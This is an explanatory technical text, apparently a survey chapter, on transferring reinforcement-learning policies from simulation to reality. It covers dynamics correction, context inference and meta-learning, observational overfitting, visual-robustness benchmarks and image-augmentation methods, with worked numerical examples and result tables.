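Suppose a hard push leaves the puck on target half the time in the simulator but only 5% of the time in reality. Each simulated success then changes the agent's reward by $\log(0.05/0.5) = -2.3$. Each simulated miss changes it by $\log(0.95/0.5) = 0.64$, because misses are more common in reality. On average, the hard push lowers the reward by 0.83, while a gentle push that works equally well in both leaves it unchanged.

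Nobody knows the real probabilities, but DARC needs only their ratio, and two classifiers can estimate it. Both learn to guess whether a stored step came from the real system or the simulator. One sees the state, the action and the next state, and the other sees only the state and the action. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Delta r = \log\frac{p(\text{real} \mid s,a,s')}{p(\text{sim} \mid s,a,s')} - \log\frac{p(\text{real} \mid s,a)}{p(\text{sim} \mid s,a)}$$

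Suppose 500 of 1,000 hard pushes succeeded in the simulator, and 5 of 100 succeeded in reality. Given a success, the odds that it was real are 5 to 500, or 0.01. Given only a hard push, they are 100 to 1,000, or 0.1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 0.1, which is the correct ratio of the real success rate (0.05) to the simulated one (0.5). The first classifier alone would give a penalty of 4.6, half of it merely because real data are scarce. In the experiments, DARC did considerably worse without the second classifier.

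Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, using a second simulation, the target, in place of the real system. In three tasks the target robot had a disabled joint, and in the fourth an obstacle blocked its way. DARC collected ten simulator steps for every target step and trained the policy only on the simulator steps. On three of the four tasks it matched or beat an agent trained directly on the target, while using 5 to 10 times fewer target steps. However, continuing to train an ordinary policy on the target worked equally well on two of the tasks.

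In another test, a humanoid received no task reward. Falling ended the episode in the target but not in the simulator. DARC taught the humanoid to stay on its feet for nearly the whole episode, because episodes continued after a fall only in the simulator.

The method can fail if something useful can happen in reality but never in the simulator, because the agent can't practise it. It can also fail if the simulator is deterministic and slightly wrong. The simulator's next state may then have zero probability in reality, which makes the penalty infinite for almost every action. The method therefore needs a simulator with enough randomness, and Eysenbach and colleagues suggest adding noise or combining several simulators.

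DARC also can't reveal that an action works better in reality than in simulation. Averaged over simulated outcomes, the correction for an action equals minus the divergence between the simulated and real outcomes, so it can lower the action's reward but never raise it. If hard pushes fail in the simulator but succeed on the real table, both the low simulated return and the correction discourage the agent from using them. The DARC paper's guarantee of a near-optimal policy excludes such cases by assuming that the best policy for the real system earns a similar return in the simulator. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) argues that this assumption often fails when the dynamics differ a lot, and shows that DARC performs worse in those cases. To address this, it treats DARC's simulated episodes as demonstrations of what should happen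 in the real system, and trains a second policy to reproduce them.

### Correcting images and scenes

These methods correct the simulator's dynamics or avoid their errors, but a policy that uses a camera must also cope with images that the simulator renders wrongly. In 2019 James and colleagues proposed RCAN, which trains a network to turn simulated pictures with random textures and lighting into a plain, standard version of the same scene. The network treats a real photograph as one more random variation and standardises it too, so the grasping policy only ever receives standard pictures. According to He and Xu, the policy grasped real objects in 70% of attempts without any training in the real world. After 5,000 real grasps its success rate was 91%, comparable to that of a system trained on 580,000.

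Later methods rebuild the real scene inside the simulator. SplatSim represents the scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs, fitted to photographs, that can be rendered from new viewpoints. Policies trained on these images succeeded in 86.25% of real trials without further training, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. Realistic images therefore closed most of the gap, and the remaining gap could come from the images or the physics.

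RialTo, which Torne and colleagues published in 2024, makes a policy more robust by training it in a digital copy of a real scene. An engineer scans a scene such as a kitchen and marks which parts move, and the system transfers a few real demonstrations into the copy. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy there under many variations, and transfers the result to the real robot as a policy that works from the robot's sensors. Across eight tasks, robustness was more than 67 percentage points higher than with imitation of the demonstrations alone. However, each copy covers only one place.

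A scan also can't supply all the physics. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that an image may show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. He and Xu warn that visual reconstruction does not remove errors in how the simulator handles contact.

### Simulators learned from video

A *world model*, a network that learns from recordings to predict what happens next, ideally for any action the robot might take, could replace the hand-written simulator. If its predictions are good enough, an agent can practise inside it. Online video offers far more recordings than any robot laboratory, but it doesn't include the forces involved or the commands a robot would have needed.

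He and Xu's survey, which runs to November 2026, describes several uses of such models, most of which do not involve training a policy by trial and error inside one. The most impressive physical result is from V-JEPA 2, which learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It reportedly moved objects with robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, planning by predicting the results of possible actions and choosing among them. DreamGen generates videos of a robot at work, infers the actions that would produce them, and uses the videos and actions as extra demonstrations for imitation. GR-1 was first trained to predict video, which raised its success on the first task in unfamiliar simulated scenes from 82.3% to 85.4%.

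UniSim comes closest to a learned training simulator, and its developers argued that such a model can replace the real world for both training and testing. NVIDIA's Cosmos is an open model that others can adapt to their own robots. However, He and Xu list the physical validation of world models as an open problem. They find that knowledge from web data transfers best for recognising objects and following language, and worst for dynamics, contact and low-level control. These last three matter most here, because a policy trained by reinforcement learning will exploit a wrongly predicted contact even if the video looks realistic.

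## Can an agent infer the changed dynamics or goal while it acts?

Even a corrected simulator differs from the real world in some ways, and engineers cannot measure every floor in advance. But the robot can learn about a floor by walking on it. If its policy has memory, it can adapt its behaviour to each floor while its weights stay fixed.

### What memory is worth

Suppose a walking robot starts on ice or rubber with equal probability and can't see which. On each step it slips with probability 0.8 on ice and 0.2 on rubber. By Bayes' rule, a slip multiplies the odds of ice by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a step without a slip divides them by 4. After one slip the odds are 4 to 1, so the probability of ice is 0.8. After two slips the odds are 16 to 1, and the probability is 0.94.

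Now suppose that long strides earn 1 per step on rubber and nothing on ice, while short strides earn 0.6 on both. Over 100 steps, a policy that must use one stride length on both floors does best with short strides, which earn 60. A robot that knew the floor from the start would average 80. A robot that takes three short strides and then switches to long ones if it has slipped at most once averages about 74. It chooses the wrong stride in about 10% of episodes, but could correct most of these mistakes by continuing to count slips.

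A neural network doesn't have to calculate these probabilities explicitly. If it has memory and trains on both floors, maximising the average return favours policies that act on the same evidence. The epistemic POMDP applies this reasoning to whatever the training data leave uncertain. But a network that takes a long history as input can be hard to train by reinforcement learning.

### Copying a teacher that knows the ground

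Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, met this difficulty with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They wanted it to cross rough ground without cameras, using only its joint sensors and a sensor for the body's motion. When they trained a network with memory directly by reinforcement learning, it failed to learn to balance and walk. They therefore split the training into two stages:

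1. A *teacher* learns to walk in simulation by reinforcement learning. Besides the robot's own measurements, it receives the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any outside push. It compresses this extra information into a vector $\bar l$ and uses that to choose an action $\bar a$.
2. A *student* receives the last two seconds of the robot's own measurements and none of the extra information. It learns to reproduce both of the teacher's outputs by minimising $(\bar a - a)^2 + (\bar l - l)^2$.

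During the second stage, the student controls the simulated robot and the teacher supplies the target outputs for every situation the robot encounters, so the student also learns what to do after its own mistakes. Throughout training, the terrain gets harder as the robot improves.

On the real robot, the student crossed mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water, although the simulator contained only rigid ground. It never failed in a forest where an earlier controller failed frequently. Two robots completed four one-hour missions in an underground robotics competition without failing. The student could also climb steps of up to 13.4 cm with a 10 kg load that had never appeared in training, while the earlier controller couldn't climb any.

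In simulation, extending the robot's memory from 0.02 to 2 seconds reduced its drift under a sideways push by 35.5%. The longer memory also helped on steps, especially when the hind legs reached an obstacle that the front legs had already met, but it made little difference on even slopes.

A student that copies the teacher doesn't learn to test the ground, because the teacher already knows what it is and never needs to. A student that can't tell ice from rubber would also learn the average of the teacher's two actions, which may suit neither floor. Walking largely avoids these problems because every step provides evidence about the ground.

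### Rapid motor adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, separate the estimate of the environment from the policy. They worked with the A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. Their method, rapid motor adaptation, also has two training stages, both in simulation:

1. An encoder $\mu$ compresses 17 numbers describing the environment, such as friction, payload and motor strength, into a vector of eight, $z = \mu(e)$. The policy receives $z$ along with the robot's current state and previous action. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.
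2. An *adaptation module* $\phi$ learns to estimate $z$ from the last half second of states and actions. It minimises $\|\hat z - z\|^2$, where $\hat z$ is its estimate.

The module starts with random weights, and the simulated robot walks using the module's poor estimates, so the training data include stumbles. On the real robot, the module updates $\hat z$ ten times a second and the policy acts a hundred times a second.

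The module estimates $z$ instead of the 17 original numbers because those may be impossible to recover. A heavier load and weaker motors can both make the legs lag behind their commands. If the two have the same effect on the robot's motion, no history can distinguish them, but the policy doesn't need that distinction.

The real A1 robot never failed in trials on sand, mud, hiking trails, tall grass and a dirt pile. It succeeded in 70% of trials down a flight of steps on a trail and in 80% across piles of cement and pebbles. It had never trained on stairs, vegetation or sinking ground. We can't tell from these success rates alone how much the adaptation module contributed, because varied terrain in training also makes a policy more robust. But the module adapted in under a second, while an earlier method for legged robots needed four to eight minutes of data in each new setting.

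*Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) uses the same kind of module on a two-legged robot, with about two seconds of history. The controller used to walk the humanoid robot Digit outdoors has no separate module. It is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and chooses actions directly from the robot's recent history. He and Xu describe its response to disturbances as *in-context* adaptation, meaning that its behaviour changes with the history while its weights stay the same.

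### When the goal is hidden too

*Meta-reinforcement learning* generalises this approach to a hidden context $c$ that may determine the reward as well as the dynamics. Training draws a new context again and again, so that the agent learns how to adapt. An ideal agent would update its belief $b$ about the context after every step:

$$b_{t+1}(c) \propto b_t(c)\;T_c(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\;p_c(r_t \mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

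If only the goal is uncertain, the factor $T_c$ is the same for every context, and all the evidence comes from rewards. Suppose an arm must push a puck to one of two unmarked spots. The puck slides the same way whichever spot is the target, but if it reaches one spot and the agent receives no reward, the other must be the target. The agent therefore needs a reward signal at deployment to infer the goal, although it can detect ice without one.

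Three methods approximate this update in different ways. RL² (Duan et al., 2016) gives a network with memory the agent's previous action and reward as extra inputs. The memory carries over between episodes while the context stays the same, and an ordinary algorithm trains the network to maximise the total return over several episodes. Trying both spots in the first episode may reduce the reward in that episode, but it increases the reward in later ones, so the agent can learn to explore.

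PEARL, by Rakelly and colleagues (2019), trains an encoder to turn past transitions into a probability distribution over a vector that describes the task. The agent draws one vector, acts for a while as if it were correct, and then updates the distribution. This method can reuse old data efficiently, but an agent that wrongly guesses the ground is rubber may take long strides on ice for a whole episode. Agents pretrained without a reward can also infer a task vector from sample rewards, though they use a different method.

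VariBAD, by Zintgraf and colleagues (2019), updates its distribution over possible tasks after every step. Its encoder learns by predicting the states and rewards of the whole episode, including future ones. The policy receives the distribution's mean and spread, so it can learn to act cautiously or explore while the task is uncertain.

Later systems used transformers and more varied tasks. In 2023 DeepMind's AdA extended the RL² approach to a huge range of generated tasks in simulated 3D worlds, and chose training tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. On new tasks from the same generator, it improved over a few attempts about as fast as human players. *Algorithm distillation*, by Laskin and colleagues, trains a transformer on records of other agents' learning, from their first attempts to their best. The transformer then improves in context on tasks held out of training,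 He and Xu report.

Adaptation may still be too slow for zero-shot use. For example, a robot that has only one attempt can't spend whole episodes exploring. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) note in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained by meta-reinforcement learning can need many thousands of steps to solve a test task reliably.

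### Does it help to give the policy an estimate?

Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, tested context estimation on a real Panda robot arm that had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. In simulation they randomised the box's mass and two friction coefficients, and in a second experiment they also randomised its centre of mass. A network with memory estimated the context from recent transitions and passed its estimate to the policy.

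They compared three ways of training the estimator. It could learn to output the true parameters, to help a second network predict the next state, or to improve the policy's own training objective. For the real tests they combined three table surfaces with four boxes. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs:

| Policy's information about the context | Real arm, fixed centre of mass | Real arm, varied centre of mass | Simulation, varied centre of mass |
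|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 32% | 68% |
| Estimate trained on true parameters | 71% | 33% | 67% |
| Estimate trained on next-state prediction | 78% | 48% | 78% |
| Estimate trained on policy objective | 78% | 31% | 59% |
| True parameters | not possible | not possible | 95% |

Iannotta and colleagues conclude that context improves transfer, but only next-state prediction clearly helped in both experiments. When the centre of mass varied, the other two estimators did no better on the real arm than a policy without an estimate. One of the three runs trained on the policy objective failed even in simulation, which lowered that method's average. With so few runs, the ranking of the three methods is uncertain. The policy given the true parameters reached 95%, so the information was valuable and the estimators recovered only part of it.

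The policy without an estimate also had no memory of earlier states, so the experiment doesn't show whether a separate estimator is better than giving the policy a memory. The paper leaves that comparison to future work.

In a simulated pendulum task where the context (gravity, length and mass) varied, the return depended heavily on the design of the estimator used to infer it. The average return was −575 without context and −384 with the true context. Transformer estimators scored between −420 and −382, but estimators that simply averaged over transitions scored between −596 and −511. Estimators that used 10 transitions often did slightly better than those that used 30, probably because the policy has to act on incomplete information until it has collected enough transitions.

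Giving a policy even the true context can make learning worse. Ndir and colleagues compared policies by the area under their learning curves, which is higher when a policy earns more reward during training. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose torso mass varied, the area was 57,552 with the mass hidden and −20,673 when the policy received it as an extra input. They don't isolate the cause. The context helped in MountainCar, where a car must climb a hill. The engine's power could be negative, so the same command could drive the car in either direction. The area was 1,722 with the power hidden and about 1.1 million when the policy received it.

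Their method trains the estimator on the policy's objective. On test contexts, it beat training the estimator to predict the next state in three of four tasks, but did much worse in MountainCar. On the real arm, next-state prediction had the better average return in both experiments.

### World models with a context

A world model can also use the context, such as the strength of gravity. Dreamer, a widely used method, learns to predict future states in a compressed form and trains its policy on sequences of these predictions. If the model doesn't account for gravity, the policy may be trained under the wrong gravity.

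Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, compared three ways of training Dreamer on varied contexts. They hid the context, appended it to the observation, or built it into the model's predictions and the policy. The table shows scores outside the training range, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert trained in the test context:

| Training | CartPole from images, new pole lengths | Walker from state measurements, new gravity and motor strength |
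|---|---|---|
| One context | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Varied, context hidden | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Varied, context appended | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Varied, context built in | 0.37 | 0.68 |

In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, building in the context helped most. When the pole was longer than any in training, this version's predicted images showed the pole with extra length, while those from the version with appended context showed the longest pole from training. But for the walker, hiding the context gave the best score in this test. Inside the training range, all three versions scored at least 0.97 on both tasks.

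Real agents rarely receive the true context, so *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) adds an encoder to Dreamer that infers the context from recent observations and actions. The method, DALI, trains the encoder to help predict the next observation. In a task where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, Röder and colleagues changed one number in the inferred context and had the model predict what would follow. The predicted ball swung faster and in a smaller arc, as it would with stronger gravity and a shorter string. The encoder had therefore learned something about the physics, although it combined two parameters in one number.

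### Changes that training did not include

An agent can only infer possibilities that it has learned to consider. Suppose the robot from the first example has trained only on ice and rubber, and then walks onto wet wood, where it slips half the time. Its belief will move at random between ice and rubber as it slips or steps firmly, and it will often be almost certain of one of them, although both are wrong. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because a floor with an initial probability of zero keeps that probability whatever the robot observes.

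He and Xu conclude that meta-learning relies on training that covers the kinds of variation the agent will meet later. They cite poor generalisation beyond narrow families of tasks in Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. Kumar and colleagues state a similar condition for rapid motor adaptation.

In DALI's experiments, scores dropped steeply outside the training ranges. In the ball-and-cup task, training covered gravity from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s² and string lengths from 0.15 to 0.45 m. Inside these ranges, every method scored between 0.92 and 0.95. The tests outside them extended gravity to 0.98 and 19.6 m/s², and string length to 0.03 and 0.6 m. There DALI scored 0.37 from state measurements and 0.27 from images, compared with about 0.20 and 0.14 for Dreamer with the context hidden. These are improvements of 88% and 96%, but DALI's policy still usually failed. DALI also beat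 versions of Dreamer that received the true context, which Röder and colleagues attribute to overfitting in those versions. On the walker, where the test conditions were less extreme, DALI scored 0.78 from state measurements, only 4% more than Dreamer with the context hidden.

If engineers know the equations of motion, they can extend the training range without building more environments. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, start with transitions from a single context $c_0$. If $s'(c)$ is the state to which a given action leads in context $c$, they approximate it for contexts near $c_0$ by

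$$s'(c) \approx s'(c_0) + (c-c_0)\,\left.\frac{d s'}{d c}\right|_{c_0}$$

The method adjusts the reward in the same way, so it also covers changed goals. The policy then trains on the adjusted transitions and receives $c$ as an input.

A puck that starts at 1 m/s on a table with a friction coefficient of 0.2 slides 25.5 cm. At 0.22, the approximation predicts 23.0 cm, and the true distance is 23.2 cm. At 0.24, it predicts 20.4 cm instead of 21.3 cm. Doubling the change in friction roughly quadruples the error, in line with the paper's proof that the error in the value function grows at most with the square of the distance from $c_0$. At 0.4, the approximation predicts that the puck won't move at all, but it would slide 12.8 cm.

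In simulated tasks with changed physics, target speeds and directions, this method performed about as well as training on real samples from nearby contexts. The method requires deterministic dynamics, known derivatives and an observable context, so something else must supply or estimate the context at deployment.

The robots could cross mud and vegetation that nobody had simulated, probably because training had covered the effects of such ground on the robot. Lee and colleagues had varied friction, pushed the simulated robot and placed steps in its way, so the student had practised recovering from slips, disturbances and blocked feet. If so, training has to include the right kinds of disturbance, but not every material that causes them. The robot must also survive long enough to detect the change. Lee and colleagues warn that their robot, which has no cameras, will walk off a cliff if someone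 commands it to.

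## Which visual changes break a policy, and do augmentation and pretrained vision prevent it?

With a camera, Lee and colleagues' walking robot could detect the cliff, but the images would also contain thousands of pixels that have nothing to do with walking. A policy trained on images can come to depend on any of them.

### How a policy learns to read the scoreboard

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding it for moving right, and then tested it on 11 new levels. Maps of the pixels that most influenced its actions highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. A training level plays out the same way every time, so the agent can use the timer to track its progress and learn when to jump without looking at the obstacles. When Song and colleagues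 showed the agent only the scoreboard, it still reached the reward at which they normally stopped training.

Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with Impala. These gains are only about 10%, so the scoreboard was probably one misleading cue among several. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as the character moves forwards.

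Song and colleagues call this *observational overfitting*. They describe the image in level $\theta$ as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\bigl(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\bigr)$$

where $f$ produces the features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the character and its enemies, $g_\theta$ produces features whose meaning changes from level to level, and $h$ combines them into one picture.

A small example shows why training doesn't separate the two. Suppose a puck lies a distance $s$ to the right of its target, and the best push is $-s$. The camera provides two numbers, the puck's position, $f = s$, and the position of its shadow, which under the training lamp is also $g = s$. A policy that pushes by $-(w_1 f + w_2 g)$ is perfect in training whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. Gradient descent from zero weights updates both weights equally, so it ends at $w_1 = w_2 = ½$. If the lamp is then moved to the other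 side, so that $g = -s$, the two terms cancel and the arm doesn't move. If training had included both lamp positions, the weights would also have had to satisfy $w_1 - w_2 = 1$, and the only solution would have been $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, which ignores the shadow.

Song and colleagues prove that something similar must happen to a linear controller in a one-step task, because gradient descent cannot remove the part of the policy that depends on level-specific features. In experiments with longer episodes, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of these features. Inserting extra linear layers into the policy reduced the gap, even though they don't let the policy compute anything new. Many policies do equally well in training, and the network's design affects which one the algorithm finds.

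### A new image acts like a new policy

As with the repainted table in the first section, a purely visual change can lower the return only by changing the agent's actions. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, state this as a theorem. Let $O_c(o \mid s)$ be the probability that state $s$ produces image $o$ under visual conditions $c$. A policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ that acts on the current image then chooses actions in each state with probabilities

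$$\pi_c(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O_c(o \mid s)$$

The theorem is that running $\pi$ on the images has the same expected return as running $\pi_c$ on the states. The proof is that an image can influence the future only through the action the agent takes, so averaging over the images doesn't change the probability of any sequence of states and actions.

For example, suppose a game character must jump over 12 gaps, and its policy clears each one with probability 0.98. It finishes 78% of the time. If a colour filter lowers that probability to 0.7, the character finishes 1.4% of the time.

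The theorem applies to policies without memory. With memory, the action also depends on earlier images, so we can't describe the policy as a function of the current state alone. The theorem also doesn't let us predict which visual changes will alter the actions. A filter can change every pixel without reducing performance if the policy still acts correctly, but changing only a few pixels can make the policy fail.

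### The Distracting Control Suite

For several years, researchers usually tested visual robustness by adding distractions to simulated control tasks. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) used six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as making a two-legged figure walk and swinging a pole upright on a cart. It varied the camera's position and the colours of objects, and played videos in the background. The physics stayed the same, and a setting from 0 to 1 controlled the strength of each change.

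The best agents trained on clean images lost half of their score at these settings:

- camera: 0.2, which allows angles up to 18° from the original and distances from 10% closer to 30% farther away
- colour: 0.6, which allows each colour channel to shift by up to 60% of its range
- background: below 0.1, where the video is a faint overlay on the original background

Training with visual changes helped most with backgrounds, somewhat with cameras and hardly at all with colours. With more training videos, agents did worse on those videos and better on new ones, but that improvement soon levelled off. Agents also learned more from moving cameras and videos than from ones that stayed fixed for an episode, perhaps because they saw more variety.

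When Stone and colleagues combined all three changes, performance fell further than multiplying the separate losses would predict. At the medium setting, the methods of the time no longer learned effective policies.

### One visual change at a time

The suite covers only three kinds of change, and its simulator is too slow to test many settings. Cherepanov and colleagues built a much faster game, in which a character runs to the right over uneven ground. They used its 93 settings to make 34 pairs of training and test conditions. The conditions in each pair differ in one visual setting, for example a black background in training and a purple one in testing. For each pair, they trained ten PPO agents that saw one image at a time, each for 25 million steps.

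| What changed | Pairs | Success in training conditions | Success in test conditions | Fall in distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look of the agent's character | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2% |
| Added characters or shapes | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30% |
| Colour of the ground | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4% |
| Added lights | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 21% |
| Image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 12% |

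Under image filters, which alter properties such as brightness or hue, the success rate fell from 83% to 11%, while the distance covered fell by only 12%. Much of this difference comes from the definition of success. A perfect run covers about 500 units, and success requires 490, so a character that hesitates at a few obstacles can cover most of the course and still fail. An agent that always presses "right" and "jump" without looking succeeds 59% of the time, more often than the trained agents did under filters. But jumping costs reward, and this blind agent's return was about −5,000, while the trained agents averaged −652 under filters.

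The order of the rows is not a general ranking of visual changes. The filters included a contrast setting of 128 (1 is normal) and a complete reversal of hue, which are harsher than swapping a circular character for a line. Cherepanov and colleagues also chose the pairs based on PPO's results in a pilot, and warn that other agents may produce a different order. The scores are the best each run reached at any point in training, recorded separately for each condition. Drops in score could be larger in practice, because picking the best moment to stop training requires testing in the new conditions.

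When agents trained on a plain black background were tested on a purple one, their success fell from 0.90 to 0.07. Agents trained on three different photographs did as well on a new photograph (0.78) as on the old ones (0.77), which fits the example with two lamps. Adding characters of 27 kinds to the scenery had no effect, but adding seven shapes that looked just like the agent's own character cut success from 0.75 to 0.06, presumably because the agent could no longer tell which shape it was controlling.

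### Repainting a house

Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, applied the same idea to more realistic scenes. An agent in a simulated house must find an object such as a bed or a fridge using a camera. For each of five houses they made copies with the same floor plan, object positions and starting points, and changed how the copies looked. They trained eight types of agent, five times in each house, and tested them in the copies without further training. The table shows the share of successful attempts for the average of all eight types and for ordinary PPO:

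| What changed | All eight types | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Small objects added as clutter | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Lighting | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Look of other objects | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Sky | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Look of the goal object | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Walls, floors and ceilings | 0.66 | 0.59 |

New surfaces hurt performance the most on average. For PPO, a different-looking bed in the same place was just as harmful, although it changed few pixels and shifted the overall distribution of colours by about one level on a scale of 255. New lighting shifted the distribution by about five levels but did PPO almost no harm. One therefore can't estimate how much a change will hurt a policy by measuring how different the image looks.

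Lighting barely mattered in the houses, where the brightness changed modestly, but it was close to the worst change in KAGE-Bench, where the game drew coloured spots of light over the scene. The two changes are not comparable, but the contrast is a reason to distrust any claim that policies are robust to "lighting" in general.

The experiment can't rule out that repainting the surfaces lowered success by removing useful information about the agent's position. Each agent trained in one house with the goal always in the same place, so it could have used a patterned wall as a landmark. The effect also varied greatly between houses. Success fell from 0.96 to 0.87 in one and from 0.90 to 0.32 in another, and because each house was repainted only once, it is unclear whether the house or the paint caused the difference.

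The effects of single changes also didn't add up to the effect of the combination. PPO's losses from the five separate changes sum to 0.94, which would leave no successes, but its loss with all the changes together was only 0.64. For TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model of the world, the separate losses sum to 0.34, but the combined loss was 0.45. Multiplying the shares of success that survive each change predicts about 0.27 for PPO, close to the actual 0.30, but about 0.68 for TD-MPC2, well above the actual 0.54. Testing changes one at a time can identify a weakness, but it can't replace testing them together.

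### Cropping the image

If variety in training teaches a policy to ignore the shadow, distorting the training images can provide that variety. This is called *image augmentation*. It resembles the randomised rendering that robotics researchers use, but it alters images after they are rendered, so it doesn't require control over the simulator.

The simplest version, known as RAD, cuts a random window out of each stored image before the network learns from it. The agent then sees the same state a few pixels to the left or right, with the same action and reward. DrQ, a closely related method, averages over several crops. Let $Q(o,a)$ be the network's estimate of the return after taking action $a$ on seeing image $o$, and let $V(o)$ be its estimate for the image as a whole. In the version that Stone and colleagues used, the network learns by reducing the squared difference between a target $y$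 and its average estimate:

$$y = r + \frac{\gamma}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V\bigl(f(o',\nu_k)\bigr), \qquad \Bigl(y - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} Q\bigl(f(o,\nu_m),a\bigr)\Bigr)^2$$

Here $o'$ is the next image, $f(o,\nu)$ is image $o$ after crop $\nu$, and $K$ and $M$ are both 2. Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the network values two crops of the next image at 8 and 10. With a single crop, the target would be 8.92 or 10.90, depending on which crop was drawn. Averaging the two gives a target of 9.91 and makes learning less noisy.

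On the undisturbed control tasks, cropping raised the average score of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, from 265 out of 1,000 to 836 with RAD and 808 with DrQ. Since nothing changed visually in these tasks, cropping clearly makes learning from pixels easier, but it doesn't make agents robust to other visual changes. The agents that lost half their score to a faint background video had trained with crops.

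### Why stronger distortions upset learning

Cropping leaves most of the image unchanged, so to prepare a policy for new backgrounds and colours, researchers use stronger distortions, such as blending in an unrelated photograph (*random overlay*) or passing the image through a random filter (*random convolution*). Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeGuV* that these distortions greatly increase the variety of images the network must handle, which slows learning and can make it unstable.

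Value learning is especially vulnerable because the network produces its own targets. Suppose the next state is worth 10, and the network values its ordinary image correctly but, having little experience of overlays, values two distorted versions at 4 and 16. With no reward on this step and a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the current state should be 9.9, but the distorted images give 3.96 or 15.84. The network learns the wrong value, then uses it to compute targets for earlier states, so the error spreads backwards. An image classifier doesn't have this problem because its labels don't depend on its own predictions, so a distorted picture of a coat is still labelled "coat".

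SVEA, a method by Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), keeps the distortion out of the target. It computes $y$ from the ordinary next image and trains the network to match it from both the ordinary current image $o$ and a distorted copy $\tilde o$:

$$\alpha\,\bigl(Q(o,a)-y\bigr)^2 + \beta\,\bigl(Q(\tilde o,a)-y\bigr)^2$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two. In the example, the target is always 9.9, and the distorted copies gradually come to have the same value as the original.

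SODA, which Hansen and Wang published the same year, goes further. As Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, explain, it separates the augmentation from the learning of the policy. The policy never trains on strongly distorted images. A second objective trains only the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a compact vector, so that the distorted image produces nearly the same vector as the ordinary one. A recent adaptation of SODA minimises

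$$\left\| \frac{\tilde z}{\|\tilde z\|} - \frac{z}{\|z\|} \right\|^2$$

where $z$ and $\tilde z$ are the vectors for the ordinary and distorted images. The method holds $z$ fixed in this step, so the distorted image has to move towards the ordinary one and not the other way round.

*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) includes that adaptation in a comparison of nine methods under seven kinds of visual change. All agents trained on clean scenes. On the DeepMind control tasks, SVEA averaged a return of 726, against 626 for DrQ-v2, whose only augmentation is shifting images by a few pixels. On four tasks with simulated robot arms, SVEA scored 83 and DrQ-v2 scored 41. Keeping distortion out of the target therefore helps, although both methods did far worse with the arms than on the control tasks.

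World models need more protection than this, because errors in encoding the image can grow with each step they predict. TD-MPC2, which predicts several steps ahead from the encoded image, scored 599 and 40, the lowest of the nine methods on both sets of tasks. VIGOR adds augmentation to TD-MPC2. Half of each training batch gets only small shifts, the other half also gets an overlay, and the model is trained to predict the same future from either kind of image. It scored 778 and 132, the best in the comparison.

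Park and colleagues also tested what happens without the half-and-half split, on two tasks of each type:

| Distortion in training | Control tasks | Robot arms |
|---|---|---|
| Small shifts only | 690 | 113 |
| Strong overlays only | 399 | 149 |
| Half with shifts, half with both | 823 | 238 |

Training with strong overlays on every image gave the worst results on the control tasks, even though the tests consisted entirely of visual changes, because the model never had a stable image to learn from. On the robot-arm tasks, where the test changes were more severe, strong overlays worked better than small shifts alone.

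How much the choice of distortion matters is less clear. Wang and colleagues argue that training with one kind of distortion biases a method towards changes of that kind, and they combine overlays with random convolutions to cover more kinds of change. Park and colleagues conclude that VIGOR's robustness doesn't depend on the choice, since it still did well with two alternatives to overlays. But overlays beat random convolutions in one of their comparisons, so the choice matters at least somewhat. None of the distortions they tried prepared the agent for a rotated camera.

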